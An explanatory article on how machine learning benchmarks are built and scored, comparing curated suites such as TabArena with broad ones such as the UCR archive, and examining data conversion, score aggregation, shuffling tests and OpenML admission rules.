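# Curated small benchmarks and broad repurposed suites in AI evaluation

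## What are the two designs, and what is a benchmark score supposed to show?

A machine learning benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to compare models. It consists of a fixed body of data, a question about the data for models to answer, and a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks combine dozens of datasets, and their creators choose between two designs. In the broad design, they gather many existing datasets, often ones collected for another purpose or converted from another kind of data, as when the outline of a leaf in a photograph becomes a series of numbers. In the curated design, they include fewer datasets, and a person traces each one to its source and checks what its labels mean.

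Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to the US defence research agency DARPA. The agency had funded ambitious projects in translation and vision and could not easily tell whether they were making progress. In the late 1980s it adopted the Common Task Framework, in which data for one concrete problem is published, anyone can build models, and the models are scored on data their builders have not seen.

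### The parts of a benchmark

A dataset is a collection of examples. Each example has inputs, called features, and usually a label, which is the correct answer for those inputs. In the MNIST dataset, the inputs are the grey levels of a small image, and the label is the handwritten digit it shows. A task is to predict a particular label from the inputs. It is called classification if the label is a category and regression if the label is a number. One set of recordings can support several tasks. The curators of the UCR archive, a collection of time series datasets, filmed two actors who either drew a replica gun or pointed a finger, and turned each action into a time series of the sideways position of the actor's hand. They made two datasets from these series, one labelled by gesture and the other by actor.

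Benchmark builders usually split each dataset into a training set, which model builders may use however they like, and a test set, which is only for scoring. A model can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is a poor guide to how it will do on new ones. The test score is the model's average error over the test examples, and it estimates the model's average error over the whole population they came from. For the estimate to hold, Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the test data played no part in building the model, that the test examples are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. Practitioners call such draws IID, for "independent and identically distributed", and they call a task IID when a random split matches how the model would be used.

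The metric is the rule that turns predictions into a number. Accuracy, the share of test examples that a model gets right, is the simplest. TabArena, a benchmark for tabular data, uses three other metrics, depending on the task. For classification with two categories, it uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. For classification with more categories, it uses log-loss, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. For regression, it uses root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a model's errors.

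A benchmark suite is a collection of datasets, each with its own task and metric, whose results the builders combine into one comparison. A leaderboard is a public list that ranks models by the combined result.

Three modalities, or kinds of data that a model takes in, recur in the debate over benchmark design. A table has one example per row and one feature per column, like a bank's records of its borrowers. A time series is a sequence of measurements taken over time, such as an electrocardiogram. A graph is a set of points with links between them, such as scientific papers joined by citations.

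Two rival families of models make predictions from tabular data. The first is gradient-boosted decision trees, usually implemented with XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. A decision tree sorts an example through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and gradient boosting adds many small trees one after another, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The second is tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN. A foundation model is a neural network trained once on a large body of data and then reused across many tasks. A tabular foundation model takes in a new task's labelled training rows together with the rows to predict, and makes its predictions without further training.

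### From many scores to one ranking

A suite of 51 datasets yields 51 scores per model, which have to be combined into one to rank models on a leaderboard. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) warns against averaging them, because error rates from different domains may not be comparable and one extreme result can outweigh many ordinary ones. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes an example from Kiri Wagstaff, in which 80% accuracy may be good enough for telling species of iris apart, but somebody about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more.

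Demšar recommended ranks instead. On each dataset the best model gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on, with tied models sharing the average of their places. A model's average rank is the mean of these numbers over all datasets, and lower is better. Here are three invented models on three invented datasets, with accuracy first and rank in brackets:

| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Average rank | Mean accuracy |
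|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91% (1) | 83% (1) | 60% (3) | 1.67 | 78.0% |
| B | 90% (2) | 82% (2) | 75% (2) | 2.00 | 82.3% |
| C | 85% (3) | 80% (3) | 78% (1) | 2.33 | 81.0% |

Model A has the best average rank because it wins two datasets by one point each. It does far worse than the other models on the third, but this affects its average rank no more than a narrow third place would have. It also has the lowest mean accuracy.

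A model's average rank also depends on which other models are included. Suppose two weak models join, both last on datasets 1 and 2 but scoring 70% and 65% on dataset 3. Model A drops to fifth on dataset 3, which worsens its average rank to 2.33, and B takes the lead with 2.00, though neither model's scores have changed. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Moritz Hardt reports that adding weak models can also reorder the leading ones in popular multi-task benchmarks for language models.

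The other common method is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each dataset counts as a match between every pair of models, and the model with the lower error wins. The method then fits one rating per model to all the results. If two models have ratings a and b, the expected chance that the first beats the second is 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)). A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected win rate of about 91%, and a gap of 120 points means roughly two wins in three. Only gaps matter, so the ratings need a reference point. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) sets the rating of a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) with default settings to 1000.

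Differences at the top are often much smaller than 400 points. In the TabArena results in *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), a report on a family of tabular foundation models, the largest Kumo model is rated 1962 and the best entry from anyone else is rated 1952. A 10-point lead implies a win rate of about 51%, but the Kumo model won 49% of the time head to head. The uncertainty intervals around the two ratings also overlap almost entirely, so the result is a tie.

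Like average rank, Elo discards the size of each win. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) showed the effect in *Lost in Aggregation* by adding hypothetical models to TabArena's 27. A model that came sixth on every dataset would top the leaderboard under both Elo and average rank. A model that came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest would miss the top ten on four of the five leaderboard metrics. Rankings of this kind favor consistent models, so they are useful for choosing a safe default but a poor guide to the best model for a particular dataset.

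### The UCR archive and TabArena

The UCR archive is an example of the broad design. Eamonn Keogh and a colleague started it at the University of California, Riverside, in 2002 with 16 datasets, when most papers on time series tested a method on one artificial dataset made by the same researchers. It reached 128 datasets in 2018, and over a thousand papers have used it. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) explain in *The UCR Time Series Archive* that the archive took any dataset somebody donated, but few people offered. Much of the rest reflects the curators' own interests, such as insects, arrowheads and stars, or what they could make with an inexpensive scanner or camera. Several of the time series began as images of leaves, fish or faces. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues accept the criticism that the origin of the data is poorly documented, and for the 2018 expansion they asked for a description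 or a published source with each new dataset.

Those leaf and fish datasets are converted, meaning they were collected in one modality and recast in another. A repurposed dataset is used for a task other than the one it was collected for, whether or not its modality changed.

TabArena, by contrast, is a curated benchmark, meaning that people checked every dataset in it against stated admission criteria. Erickson and colleagues started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, after judging by hand whether each one represented a real prediction problem using tabular data. They object to automatic collection that aims for as many datasets as possible.

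The labels "broad" and "curated" describe how a suite was put together, regardless of its size. BeyondArena, a follow-up to TabArena that includes harder kinds of tables, is curated even though it has 142 datasets, more than the UCR archive. According to *Beyond IID* (2026), its curators chose them from 1,128 candidates, and a person reviewed each one.

### What "small" can mean

People often call curated benchmarks small, which can mean few datasets, few test items in each dataset, or little effort per dataset. TabArena has only 51 datasets, but each has at least 500 training rows. According to *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a tabular model, 20 of them have between 10,000 and 100,000 rows and two have more. The UCR archive has two and a half times as many datasets, but one of them, Beef, has only 30 test items, so a single item changes accuracy by more than three percentage points.

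With so few test items, tiny differences in the data can noticeably change the accuracy. A researcher once wrote to the archive's curators because they had both run the same deterministic method but got accuracies that differed by as much as 6% on some datasets. One had rounded the data to six decimal places and the other to eight, and often this had changed the result for only a single test case.

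Curating a benchmark inherently takes a lot of work. BeyondArena describes its manual review as "extremely labor-intensive". A curated benchmark may still have few items, since good data on a question can come from a modest study. BeyondArena accepts datasets with as few as 100 training rows.

When a dataset has few test items, its score is noisy, so TabArena repeats the split up to ten times on its smaller datasets and averages the results. Having few datasets is a different problem, because the ranking might not hold on another dataset, and adding rows to the existing ones does not help with that. As Demšar points out, when researchers compare models across datasets, the sample size is the number of datasets.

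### Two uses for a score

In the 1960s, buyers ran benchmark programs on rival computers to decide which one to purchase. The programs represented the buyer's own work, so choosing the best computer and predicting how useful it would be were nearly the same task. With machine learning benchmarks, these have become separate tasks. Raji and colleagues distinguish a benchmark as a "tool for algorithmic selection" from a benchmark as a "marker of expected model achievement in deployment", and they object when people present the former as the latter. One of their examples is from January 2021, when Microsoft announced that its language model DeBERTa had passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight English-language tasks, and said that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

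The same distinction applies to the UCR archive. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced its 128 datasets to their sources. They still consider the archive a reasonable way to compare algorithms, but reject its overall ranking as a measure of readiness for real use.

When a benchmark is used only to compare algorithms, its ranking of the models has to hold outside the test, but the scores themselves don't. The best evidence that this can happen comes from ImageNet, a contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Freiesleben and Zezulka review a study in which researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set using the original procedure and ran the old models again. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14%, but the models kept their order. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores support claims about which model is better at classifying images, but not claims about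 how often a model will be wrong.

A benchmark that stands in for real use has to meet a stricter standard, because its task has to match what the user will do and its metric has to reflect how much each mistake matters to the user. WeatherBench, a suite for global weather forecasting, uses excellent data and metrics that meteorologists endorse. GraphCast, a neural network, beat the leading operational forecasting system on several of those metrics. But its forecasts tend to blur at longer range, because a smooth guess hedges against error, and the standard scores penalise missed storms too lightly. An energy company that plans around wind speeds could not choose a model from the leaderboard alone.

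Even the correct train-test split depends on the user. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same card payment records. Alice investigates past fraud, so the payments she needs to classify come from the same period as the ones she trains on, and a random split estimates her model's error fairly. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. For him, a random split would understate the error of any model that exploits information from the future.

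The right design therefore depends on the purpose. When the goal is to separate algorithms, a strange label may do little harm if models rank on it as they would on tasks that people care about, and a large collection dilutes the quirks of any one dataset. For predicting performance in use, one dataset with the right question and the right split is more useful than a hundred without them, which is why the hours a curator spends on each source are valuable.

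But the case for breadth depends on that "if". Hardt considers rankings the main result that carries over from a benchmark to other settings, and notes that ImageNet models kept their order even on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. He does not extend the claim to multi-task suites for language models, where rankings are less stable. The ImageNet evidence also covers only photographs given to models as images, not data such as a leaf's outline converted to a time series.

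## What happens to a task when its data are converted from another modality?

Conversion changes a dataset's inputs and keeps its labels. If someone has already labeled a photograph as a horse, a benchmark builder who needs a table or a sequence only has to convert the photograph to that form. The conversion usually discards some information. It also changes which methods make a fair comparison, because the field that collected the data usually has methods designed for the original form. A sequence model may beat every other sequence model on flattened photographs and still do far worse than an ordinary image classifier given the original photographs.

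### What each conversion discards

The simplest conversion turns an image into a row of a table. Laying the pixel rows of a 28-by-28 MNIST digit end to end gives one table row with 784 columns, each holding a grey level. The table keeps every pixel value but does not record which pixels were neighbours. The pixel to the right is one column along and the pixel below is 28 columns along, but a decision tree treats both as unrelated features. Shuffling the columns in the same way for every image leaves the tree's accuracy about the same, although a person could no longer recognise the digits.

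The specialised method for images is a convolutional network, which passes small filters over patches of neighbouring pixels and can therefore detect the same stroke anywhere in the picture. Any claim about recognising digits should be tested against such a network. Comparing only tabular models shows which performs best without the pixel layout, but few people who have images would choose to work that way. TabArena's curators exclude tables converted from images.

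An image can also become a sequence. *Long Range Arena* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2020) tests models on long inputs, and three of its six tasks began as pictures. One uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Tay and colleagues converted each 32 by 32 photograph to greyscale, with 256 possible values per pixel, and read the pixels row by row as a sequence of 1,024 symbols. This removes the colour and puts vertical neighbours 32 positions apart, so a model has to learn from the training examples that position 500 is related to position 532. Tay and colleagues forbade the obvious shortcut of first processing the pixels with a small convolutional network.

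The other two picture tasks show two small circles among dashed lines, and the model has to decide whether a dashed path connects the circles. Pathfinder drawings are 32 by 32 pixels, which again makes 1,024 symbols. Path-X drawings are 128 by 128, which makes 16,384 symbols, so the two ends of a path can be thousands of positions apart.

The loss is deliberate here. Tay and colleagues wanted to test whether a model could connect distant parts of a long input, and flattening a picture is an easy way to create that distance. Other sequence models are the right comparison for that purpose, but a claim about vision should be tested against an image model given the original picture.

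For the outline datasets in the UCR archive, a program traces the edge of an object in a picture and records a number at each step, typically the distance from the object's centre, so a leaf with five lobes gives a curve with five peaks. This discards the leaf's colour, its veins and everything else inside the edge. The fair comparison for identifying leaves is with an image classifier that uses the original photographs, which retain this information.

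The resulting series has an order but no time axis. Swelam and colleagues count 49 such datasets among the archive's 128, including outlines and spectra, which record how a sample responds to light at each wavelength. They point out that trend, periodicity and warping have no direct counterpart in these data. Dynamic time warping, a classic method that stretches and squeezes one series to match another, makes sense when two people perform the same gesture at different speeds, but a leaf's outline has no speed. It also has no natural beginning, so the curators often rotated the outlines to a common starting point. If the stem then falls at about the same step in every series, each step works like a column in a table, and a tabular model also becomes competitive.

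A more recent kind of conversion turns images into questions. D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues (2026) did this in *MMBU* with 410 biomedical image datasets to test vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Of the 410 datasets, 250 came with class labels, 84 with masks marking particular structures and 76 with boxes around objects. The researchers saved every image as a PNG file and combined it with a question template. Each kind of task has a closed form, with a list of possible answers, and an open form, in which the model produces its own.

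Some of the original formats hold more than a single flat image. A NIfTI file, for example, usually contains a three-dimensional scan that a radiologist would view slice by slice, while a PNG file holds one flat image. The question format also affects the score. D'Cunha and colleagues report that on whole-image classification, the average F1 of 21 models (a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) was 0.24 higher with closed questions than with open ones. Part of that gap may come from scoring, since another language model judged whether each open answer meant the same as the label. Some closed questions can also be answered without the image. In a check on five models, three scored between 0.20 and 0.23 from the text alone, compared with 0.18 for random guessing.

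A fair comparison for each converted dataset would include a classifier trained on that dataset's own images. MMBU's main comparison includes only vision-language models and random guessing. Its best closed score for whole images is 0.478, against 0.199 for guessing. Without a specialised classifier, readers can't tell how much of the remaining error is avoidable. In a separate test with more detailed questions, the best of eight models, Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 45% accuracy over eight types of task.

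Graph researchers have converted images too. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, criticise two datasets that divide photographs into patches of similar pixels and link the patches. They see no theoretical or empirical reason to expect this coarse version of a photograph to help detect objects. An earlier graph suite did the same with CIFAR-10, which vision researchers had long ago solved. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues have a similar complaint about molecules. A flat graph of atoms and bonds omits the atoms' positions in space, which many chemical properties depend on, so the fair comparison is with a method that uses the three-dimensional structure.

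### Why builders convert anyway

Converting a dataset reuses its labels, which are often its most expensive part. D'Cunha and colleagues accepted only datasets with human-made labels. Experts first identified 122 datasets that fit a list of topics, and a search agent then found about 1,200 more candidates in public repositories. Five experts reviewed the pool and removed datasets with problems such as missing annotations, corrupted files or unclear licences. This left 440 datasets, of which the team used 410. They would have needed hundreds of separate imaging studies to match that breadth with new data.

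Conversion can also produce test items that are less likely to have appeared in models' training data. When building MMBU, D'Cunha and colleagues excluded datasets that developers often use to train medical models. They then compared several medical models with the general models they were adapted from. On three older medical benchmarks, every medical model did better than its general counterpart. On the matching parts of MMBU, OctoMed still did better, MedGemma did about the same and the Lingshu models did worse. Overlap with training data may explain the gains on the older benchmarks, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

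The third argument for conversion is that it tests whether a method works beyond the data it was designed for. Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, ran one procedure on 95 datasets from seven modalities: images, audio, speech, text, molecules, time series and tables. The total overstates the variety, since 67 of the datasets are ordinary tables. The other 28 come from only 22 sources, because Lafrance counts a source once for each way of turning it into numbers. Two collections of everyday sounds account for seven of the 28.

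For all 28 datasets, the tabular model received extracted features rather than raw pixels or sound waves. A specialised network turned each photograph into a list of 512 or 768 numbers, called an embedding, and standard formulas turned each time series into 22 summary statistics. Two of the procedure's four versions classified these numbers with the tabular foundation model TabICL, and the other two used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Some versions first used a small network to pull examples of the same class closer together. Performance on a validation set determined which version was used for each dataset.

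Against the strongest of several lightweight methods on the same numbers, the procedure won or tied on 77.1% of 35 mixed datasets (the 28 datasets plus seven tables) and on 91.5% of 59 further tables. Differences of up to one percentage point counted as ties. The gain was about zero on 30 of the 35 mixed datasets and averaged 12.6 points on the other five, which were all sound recordings.

Lafrance's most useful result is that the measured gain depends on the baseline. An earlier version of the study compared the new procedure with an untuned linear classifier and found gains of around 41 points on three audio datasets. On one of them, the linear classifier reached about 23% and the new procedure about 64%. When Lafrance tuned XGBoost on the same features, it reached about 45%, which reduced the gain to 19 points. Specialised networks fine-tuned end to end usually do better still, but take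 4 to 200 times the computing time.

The study therefore supports using a tabular model as a fast final step after a specialised network has extracted the features. It provides no evidence that the same model could classify photographs from raw pixel values arranged in table rows.

### The Long Range Arena and its training rule

The Long Range Arena is the best-known suite built largely from converted data, and its history shows how easily people can misread scores on such data. Tay and colleagues built it to compare versions of the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, that need less computation. A Transformer compares every symbol in its input with every other, so doubling the input's length roughly quadruples the work. By 2020 researchers had proposed many more efficient versions, but each group tested its own on different tasks.

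Besides the three picture tasks, the arena has three others. ListOps asks for the result of a nested calculation, such as the maximum of several numbers, one of which is the median of a list. A text task asks whether a film review is positive. A retrieval task asks whether one scientific paper cites another. To make the text longer, Tay and colleagues fed it to the models character by character, which lowered their accuracy. Without pretraining, models that reach accuracies in the high 80s when they read the film reviews as words reach only the mid 60s when they read them as characters.

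Long Range Arena also rules out pretraining, in which a model first learns general patterns from data without labels. Many papers had compared a new design that was pretrained with an old one that was not, so nobody could tell whether the design or the pretraining had helped. Every model therefore starts with random settings and learns only from the labelled examples. The ordinary Transformer reached 42% on the CIFAR-10 task, where guessing gives 10%, and no model learned anything on Path-X.

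A different family of models soon did much better. A state space model reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary. If u is the input at step n and x is the summary, then

x_n = A·x_(n−1) + B·u_n, with output y_n = C·x_n.

Here A, B and C are tables of numbers that the model learns. An input from k steps ago contributes C·A^k·B times its value to the current output. If the powers of A shrink slowly, old inputs keep their influence. S4, the best-known model of this kind, gives A a special form and starting values for that reason. It averaged 86.1% on the arena and scored 96% on Path-X. Many researchers cited the Transformer's poor results as a reason to design new architectures.

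Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023), in *Never Train from Scratch*, noticed that this did not fit with results elsewhere, where pretrained Transformers were already summarising long texts and completing code. They added a pretraining stage that used only the task's own training data. In one version, they hid some of the symbols (half of them in the picture tasks) and trained the model to fill them in. In the other, the model predicted each next symbol. They then trained it on the labels. They call this self-pretraining, and it addresses the concern behind the arena's rule because no model gets any outside data.

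The table compares accuracies in per cent. The small Transformers are the size originally used in the arena, and one of them was pretrained to predict the next symbol. The larger Transformer learned by filling in hidden symbols.

| Task | Small Transformer, from scratch | Small Transformer, self-pretrained | Larger Transformer, self-pretrained | S4, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.4 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 59.6 |
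| Film reviews | 64.3 | 88.8 | 91.0 | 86.8 |
| Paper retrieval | 57.5 | 90.4 | 91.6 | 90.9 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 42.4 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Pathfinder | 71.4 | 88.5 | 94.2 | 94.2 |
| Path-X | 50 (chance) | 88.1 | 93.0 | 96.4 |
| Average | 53.7 | 81.8 | 86.2 | 86.1 |

The small Transformer's average rose from 53.7 to 81.8, and the larger model matched S4. (Tay and colleagues reported 54.4 for the small Transformer because they left Path-X out of the average.) Scores on the two text tasks rose by 25 and 33 points, although their data were never converted from another modality. The low scores therefore came from the rule that models start from scratch, and conversion alone cannot explain them.

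Model size mattered as well. The larger Transformer, which also used a newer way of marking positions, averaged 74.3 without pretraining, more than half of the way from 53.7 to 86.2. Self-pretraining takes extra computing time, but Amos and colleagues found that significant gains remained when models with and without it had the same amount.

The Transformer that averaged 86.2 was pretrained, while the S4 that averaged 86.1 was not. When S4 is pretrained the same way, it averages 86.8, about half a point ahead of the Transformer. That lead comes entirely from the image tasks. S4 is ahead on CIFAR-10, Pathfinder and Path-X, and the Transformer is slightly ahead on ListOps and both text tasks. Flattened images may therefore still favour a design like S4's, but now by a few points at most.

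Researchers still use the arena, mainly to compare new sequence models with modest computing resources. *LUNA* (2025), which presents a form of attention that needs less computation, takes its data, splits and training settings from the arena's official code. *WaveSSM* (2026) presents state space models that beat S4 on four of the six tasks but cannot run Path-X. Language-model researchers have largely turned to other tests. *BABILong* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), describes the arena as a poor fit for modern language models. The arena's sequences are at most about 16,000 symbols long, and models need fine-tuning on each task.

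Some evidence also suggests that the arena's rankings do not carry over to other long sequences. *Holographic Global Convolutional Networks for Long-Range Prediction Tasks in Malware Detection* (2024) reports that average arena scores had no correlation with scores on any of the malware tasks, even though the arena's own tasks correlated strongly with one another. The model that was best at detecting malware beat S4 on only one of the six arena tasks. Malware detection is a single application, but its inputs are naturally long, and people want such models for that kind of data.

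### Does the dataset need the ability at all?

In the arena, good models scored badly for a reason unrelated to the ability under test. A model can also score well on a dataset without the ability the dataset is supposed to require. Researchers can test for this by removing the relevant information and checking whether accuracy falls.

For time series, the relevant information is the order of the measurements. In *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025) randomly reordered the time steps of a dataset, using the same reordering for every series in the training and test sets. A tabular model loses no information, because each column still holds values from a single time step, but a time series model loses the shapes it relies on, because neighbouring values are no longer consecutive in time.

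They ran two time series classifiers on the 112 UCR datasets whose series all have the same length. MiniRocket slides many small filters along a series, and Catch-22 computes 22 summary features, most of which depend on order. Each classifier ran five times on the original and five times on the shuffled data, with new splits and new shuffles. Zhang and colleagues counted a dataset as barely affected if the average accuracy did not fall, or if

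|original accuracy − shuffled accuracy| ≤ original standard deviation + shuffled standard deviation,

where the standard deviations measure how much accuracy varied over the five runs. By this rule, shuffling barely affected 38 datasets (34%) for MiniRocket and 36 (32%) for Catch-22. With twice the margin, the figures rise to 55 and 56, about half of the datasets.

The rule is lenient towards noisy datasets. If accuracy varies by 4 points from run to run in both conditions, a fall of 8 points still counts as no change, and many UCR datasets are small enough to be noisy. By a stricter count, each classifier did at least as well after shuffling as before on 12 datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that order adds little beyond what a table already provides. A second comparison also suggests that order adds little. On 44 datasets, Rotation Forest, a tabular method that ignores order,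 came within the same margin of HIVE-COTE 2, one of the strongest time series classifiers.

They offer two explanations. The first is that some datasets are really tables. In Strawberry, for example, each series is a spectrum, and a given position is the same wavelength in every sample. Eight UCR datasets are spectra of this kind. The second is that other datasets are true sequences, but trimmed so neatly that the distinguishing shape always appears in nearly the same place. Swelam and colleagues say the same of outlines that share a starting point. Conversion is therefore one cause among several. Many of the archive's labels are also artificial, which is a separate problem.

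To repair the archive, Zhang and colleagues added smooth random padding to both ends of every series. The total length of the padding is fixed, between 10% and 50% of the original series, but it is split randomly between the two ends, so the position of the informative shape varies. On this version, UCR Augmented, the rankings shifted noticeably. Tabular methods and others that depend on fixed positions fell, and some neglected time series methods did well. UCR Augmented better tests whether a method can find a pattern wherever it occurs. For spectra, though, the random shift creates a difficulty that doesn't exist in the laboratory, where the instrument reports the wavelength of each reading.

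The order of a sequence can also matter little in data that nobody converted from another modality. *EBES* (2024) tests models on sequences of events, such as hospital records and purchases. Shuffling the events clearly hurt results on some datasets, including the MIMIC-III hospital records, but on others it made little difference, and sometimes the average score rose.

### Graphs without their links

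A graph usually has features for each point as well as links between points, so researchers can remove either one. In a citation network, for example, the words in a paper may predict its subject better than its references do. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues describe cases in which graph neural networks, which pass information along the links, learn chance patterns in the links and do worse than models that never receive them. They ask benchmark builders to always include well-tuned baselines that don't use the links.

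*GraphBench* (Stoll, Qian and colleagues, 2025) includes two models that ignore the links in a graph. One is a plain neural network that looks at each point separately, and the other, DeepSets, also pools information from all the points. One of the benchmark's tasks is to predict how much engagement users of the social network Bluesky will get on future posts, given their earlier posts and a graph of who interacted with whom. With the graph of reposts, a standard graph network had an average error of 0.83, compared with 0.87 for the plain network and 0.92 for DeepSets. So the links help, although even the best models in these tests explained less than 18% of the variation in engagement.

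A baseline that ignores the links shows only whether links help. In *No Metric to Rule Them All*, Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025) built RINGS, which alters links and features separately. It can delete every link, connect every pair of points or replace the links with random ones, and it can replace the features with random numbers or a unique tag for each point. They tuned three standard graph networks on each version of 13 popular datasets, ran the best one 100 times and tested whether the scores differed by more than chance would explain.

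If a task needs both links and features, networks should do better on the original version than on any altered one. Only the datasets COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1 passed. Five others met none of the requirements. On DD, a collection of protein structures, random links gave better results than the real ones. On Enzymes, the networks did better with no links.

A failure of this kind could come from the data or from the task. To separate the two, Coupette and colleagues used a second test that ignores the labels. For each graph, they calculated the distance between every pair of points, once from the links and once from the features. If the two sets of distances are nearly the same, one is redundant. They also measured how much the distances in each set vary from pair to pair. Two Reddit datasets failed the first test but did well on the second, so Coupette and colleagues suggest finding better tasks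 for them. They recommend retiring COLLAB, which passed the first test but did poorly on the second. They judged only MolHIV, NCI1 and a peptide dataset worth keeping unchanged.

The first test and Zhang and colleagues' test share a weakness. When removing information makes no difference to performance, the dataset may not require that information, or the tested models may be unable to use it. All three networks in RINGS pass messages along links, and a different kind of model might find useful information in the links that these three miss.

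### Letting models choose the datasets

This weakness matters more when people use the test to choose what goes into a benchmark. *MulTaBench* (2026) covers tables that come with images or text, such as a patient's age and smoking status next to a chest X-ray. Tabular models cannot take in an X-ray directly, so people usually turn it into an embedding with a general-purpose network. Such networks preserve an image's broad content, such as whether it is an X-ray or a mammogram, but can lose small details such as faint signs of inflammation. *MulTaBench* aims to include datasets on which this loss matters and a network adjusted to the task would recover the detail.

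Five tabular models made predictions on every candidate dataset in four setups: the table alone, the image or text alone, both with a standard embedding, and both with an embedding fine-tuned to the task. A dataset was included only if at least three of the five models did better with both kinds of input than with either alone, and better again with the fine-tuned embedding. Of 56 datasets from earlier text benchmarks, 41% met both conditions, as did five of 16 existing image datasets. The final benchmark has 40 datasets, half with images and half with text.

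The filter can favour the kind of method used to build it. It keeps datasets on which lightly fine-tuning the last three layers of a small network worked. If this fine-tuning is too weak to recover a vital detail in the images, the filter excludes the dataset, although it may be one of the best tests for a stronger method. The filter also excludes datasets on which standard embeddings are good enough, which removes cases where simpler methods would match or beat those that fine-tune. ConTextTab, a model that relies on standard text embeddings, had the best results on an earlier benchmark called CARTE but came behind every method with fine-tuned embeddings on MulTaBench. Three of the people who built MulTaBench had also developed TabSTAR, which trains its text network on the task, the approach that the filter favours.

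Datasets can also pass the filter by chance. If fine-tuning made no real difference on any dataset, about half would still meet the second condition, and the fine-tuned version would look better on those. About half of the text datasets that met the first condition did also meet the second (77% met the first and 41% met both), so the pass rate alone proves little. The results before filtering are better evidence, because fine-tuned embeddings beat standard ones on average across all 56 text datasets with each of the five models.

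MulTaBench repeated its dataset selection with other sets of five models from a pool of ten. The list of accepted datasets stayed largely the same, even when two sets had no model in common. Five tabular models not used in the selection also did better with fine-tuned embeddings. These checks largely remove the concern that the filter favours particular tabular models. They do less to address the concern about the fine-tuning remedy, because every model used embeddings fine-tuned in the same way.

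The builders accept that the benchmark cannot fairly rank the five original models, and say that it is not meant for ranking models in general. They also released 40 more datasets that met only the first condition, so the table and the image or text both help, but fine-tuning may not. A method that does best on the first 40 datasets but less well on the second 40 is good at recovering lost detail but a poor default for tables with images or text.

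## Which criteria decide what gets in, and how much survives them?

MulTaBench chose its datasets by running models on them, but most benchmark builders write down admission criteria and apply them to a pool of candidates. A program can check some criteria from the file, such as how many rows a table has. Other criteria depend on facts that aren't in the file, such as why the data was collected, and a person has to look those up. When researchers reread the sources for each dataset in popular tabular suites, they rejected most of the datasets.

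### Rules that a program can apply

OpenML is a website that hosts many thousands of datasets, which anyone can upload. It stores tasks, each of which fixes the column to predict, the train-test splits and the metric. Because OpenML records the number of rows, columns and classes in a standard form, a researcher can filter the whole collection with a few lines of code. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites* (Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2021) describes tools for this and a suite built with them, OpenML-CC18, which has 72 classification tasks drawn from the datasets on the site up to mid-2018.

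Most of the suite's basic rules keep the datasets usable with ordinary software and hardware. A dataset must have between 500 and 100,000 rows, so that almost any computer can train on it. It must have fewer than 5,000 features, counting each value of a categorical column as a separate feature, so that it fits in memory. Every class needs at least 20 rows, because the suite uses ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten parts and tests on each in turn. The smallest class must have more than a twentieth as many rows as the largest. The suite excludes tables made up mostly of zeros, since some models handle them badly. It also excludes datasets whose rows depend on time or come in groups, such as several rows per patient, because they need special splits.

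A dataset can meet all the numerical limits and still be an odd test of tabular models. The suite includes CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. OpenML lists it as a table of 60,000 rows and 3,073 columns, one for the label and 3,072 for the colour values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Its ten classes are perfectly balanced, with 6,000 images each.

Size checks don't catch near-duplicates either. *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100* (2017) lists the 100 datasets in the suite's predecessor. Six of them describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits, each with a different set of features computed from the images. Another three (mnist_784, optdigits and pendigits) also contain handwritten digits. One of the rules excluded subsets of larger datasets, but it didn't exclude the six because none is a subset of another. An average rank over the suite therefore counted digit recognition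 at least nine times out of 100.

Because numerical limits were not enough, Bischl and colleagues added rules that they call "more opinionated". These excluded artificial data, subsets of larger datasets, datasets without a source or reference, and tasks with an altered label, such as one with merged classes or a number split into categories. They admit that the line between artificial and simulated data is blurred, and they removed a dataset whenever they were in doubt. They also spent months inspecting and correcting datasets by hand. A program can therefore enforce OpenML-CC18's limits on size and balance, but everything else depends on what a person notices.

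They later found that they had mistakenly included four datasets that break the suite's own rules. *Sick* is a version of another dataset with several classes merged. *Electricity* has features related to time. *Balance_scale* is artificial. *Mnist_784* contains many digits from each writer, so a fair split has to keep each writer's digits together. Counting rows or classes would not reveal any of these problems.

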